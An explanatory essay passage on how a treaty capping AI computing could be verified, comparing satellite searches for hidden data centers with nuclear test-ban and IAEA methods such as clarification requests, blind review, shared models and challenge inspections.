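| Do all parties see the same data? | Yes, from the international network | Mostly not, since the agency keeps much of it confidential | Not if each state relies on its own satellites and informants |
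| Can a visit settle the doubt? | Often, but no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force | Usually, through measurements and samples | Yes for a cold store, less surely for an empty hall |
| How long do checks take? | Hours for an event list, days for an inspection team to arrive | Days to months | Hours to weeks, plus any time spent negotiating access |

The biggest disadvantage of a search for hidden computing is that AI chips leave behind nothing like radioactive material when someone removes them. After a suspected nuclear test, a monitoring station may detect radioactive gas that no earthquake produces. Inside a nuclear plant, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory, a method Göttsche and Glaser call very effective and inexpensive. In a search for hidden computing, an inspector who found an empty hall with heavy cooling and power equipment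 might have arrived after the chips were removed, or the hall might be a failed cryptocurrency mine.

A visit is most useful when the suspicion is false. If a suspected hidden data center were actually a frozen food warehouse, inspectors could recognize that in minutes, while checking a suspected underground nuclear test might take weeks of drilling and sampling. An ordinary data center would take longer to check than the warehouse, because inspectors would need to identify the chips and perhaps find out what the chips were being used for.

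### An alert may trigger only a question

A compute treaty could allow states to use an alert only to request clarification. The test-ban treaty encourages states to ask each other first and requires an answer within 48 hours. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous findings in AI verification: a question, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the suspected state's computing would be paused while the investigation continues.

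Asking State B about the building takes little effort, and even a false answer is useful because State A can check it. If State B claims that the building is a cold store, State A can look for refrigerated trucks. The main objection is that asking warns a violator. At eight chips per server, 10,000 chips fit in about 1,250 servers, which a well-prepared crew might remove in a few days. State A could photograph the site just before asking and as often as possible afterward, since trucks at a supposedly quiet warehouse could be a sign that servers are being removed.

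Asking about a building could also expose an informant and put him in danger if only he knew about it. State A could hide the 22 flagged buildings from the earlier example among 78 others and ask about all 100. State B would have more forms to fill in, but it couldn't tell which buildings State A suspected. The answers for the other 78 would also show how honest owners usually respond.

Baker and colleagues list a harsher option, imposing part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, on the basis of ambiguous evidence. They want to deter a state from combining many small, unclear violations into a large one. This would be a bad rule for a satellite search, because a country with many cold stores and factories would produce many ambiguous findings and be penalized for them without having done anything wrong.

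### Published error rates and review without the score

State A could also publish its software's error rates before searching, so that other governments could judge how much an alert proves. It could measure the false-positive rate through the earlier test on its own territory. Most of the work would be in the domestic inspections, which would have to be honest, perhaps with foreign observers present.

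One objection to publishing the true-positive rate is that it would show a violator what the software misses. If the software found few clusters below 3 megawatts, State B would build one at 2 megawatts. State A could avoid this by publishing only the false-positive rate, f. Since the software can't flag more than 100 percent of covert sites, an alert can multiply the odds of a violation by at most 1 / f. With f at 0.1 percent, that limit is 1,000, close to the 950 in the earlier worked example.

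Before anyone made an accusation, a second team could review the file without seeing the score or the first team's conclusion. This is meant to keep the second team from repeating an earlier error, since people's mistakes tend to follow the machine's. Analysts at the test-ban center, by contrast, start from the automatic list. Reviewing the 22 flagged buildings mixed with 22 others, at four hours each, would take one analyst a little over four weeks.

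Intelligence agencies would object to showing sensitive sources to more people. The score may also contain real information that the second team would lack. State A could deal with this by recording the team's judgment before revealing the score. The second team would also need authority to request different evidence.

### Shared data and models

The parties could copy the test-ban center more closely by pooling commercial satellite images, trade data and the software that scores them. State B could then run the software on the disputed building and point to the cooling units that raised its score. The parties would have to pay for images and a technical staff both sides trusted, and they would still disagree about what some images meant, as the United States and China did over the 2020 recordings.

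Sharing the model poses a serious security risk because State B could test disguises on it until a real data center received a low score. State A could instead keep the model secret and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an accusation, a neutral laboratory could examine the model and confirm that State A had not changed the software or its threshold to catch State B. This would protect against manipulation, but the model could still contain an honest mistake.

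States would also keep their best satellite images secret. The test-ban treaty allows for this by letting a government base an inspection request on its own intelligence, on data from the shared monitoring network, or on both. A compute treaty could let states search with secret data but require them to share enough evidence before the other parties acted.

Under the test-ban treaty, states also share information about large chemical explosions, such as mining blasts, so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. A compute treaty could similarly extend its list of declared data centers to cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores. Owners would dislike the paperwork. Inspectors would also have to visit a random sample of these sites, because a violator could register a hidden cluster as a cold store.

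### Challenge inspections

Under the test-ban treaty, a state that wants an inspection must present its evidence. The suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain, and the Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the Council's 51 members. Inspectors then arrive no later than six days after the request. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. At the naval base, State B could cover its ships and take the inspectors straight to the freezers.

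This procedure would be too slow for a long list of suspected sites. An inspection may last 60 days, plus an extension of up to 70, and no state has to accept two at once. Inspecting 22 buildings for 60 days each would take more than three and a half years. A compute treaty would need visits of a day or two, which should be enough to rule out most buildings that only resemble hidden computing sites.

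Six days might also give State B time to empty the building. The parties could place observers at the gates to check what left while the council deliberated. The United States and the Soviet Union relied heavily on this kind of monitoring at two missile factories under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Göttsche and Glaser describe it as treating a site like a "black box", because the observers look only at what enters and leaves. State B would have to agree to the observers in advance, and it would probably demand the same rights in State A.

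Requiring a vote before an inspection protects states from harassment, but it also lets a violator's allies block the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council objects within 12 hours. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

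That embarrassment would be common under a compute cap. In the earlier example, about 20 of the 22 inspections would find an innocent site. The test-ban treaty sensibly allows penalties for "frivolous or abusive" requests rather than for mistaken ones. A state that abuses the process may have to pay the costs and can temporarily lose its right to request inspections. Penalties under a compute treaty should likewise depend on the evidence behind a request. Otherwise, states would stop requesting inspections and rely on their suspicions.

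Inspectors can also reach the right answer and still fail to restrain an accuser. In 2002, the United States argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes that American officials thought were for enriching uranium. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the program or wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own investigators later found no revived nuclear program.
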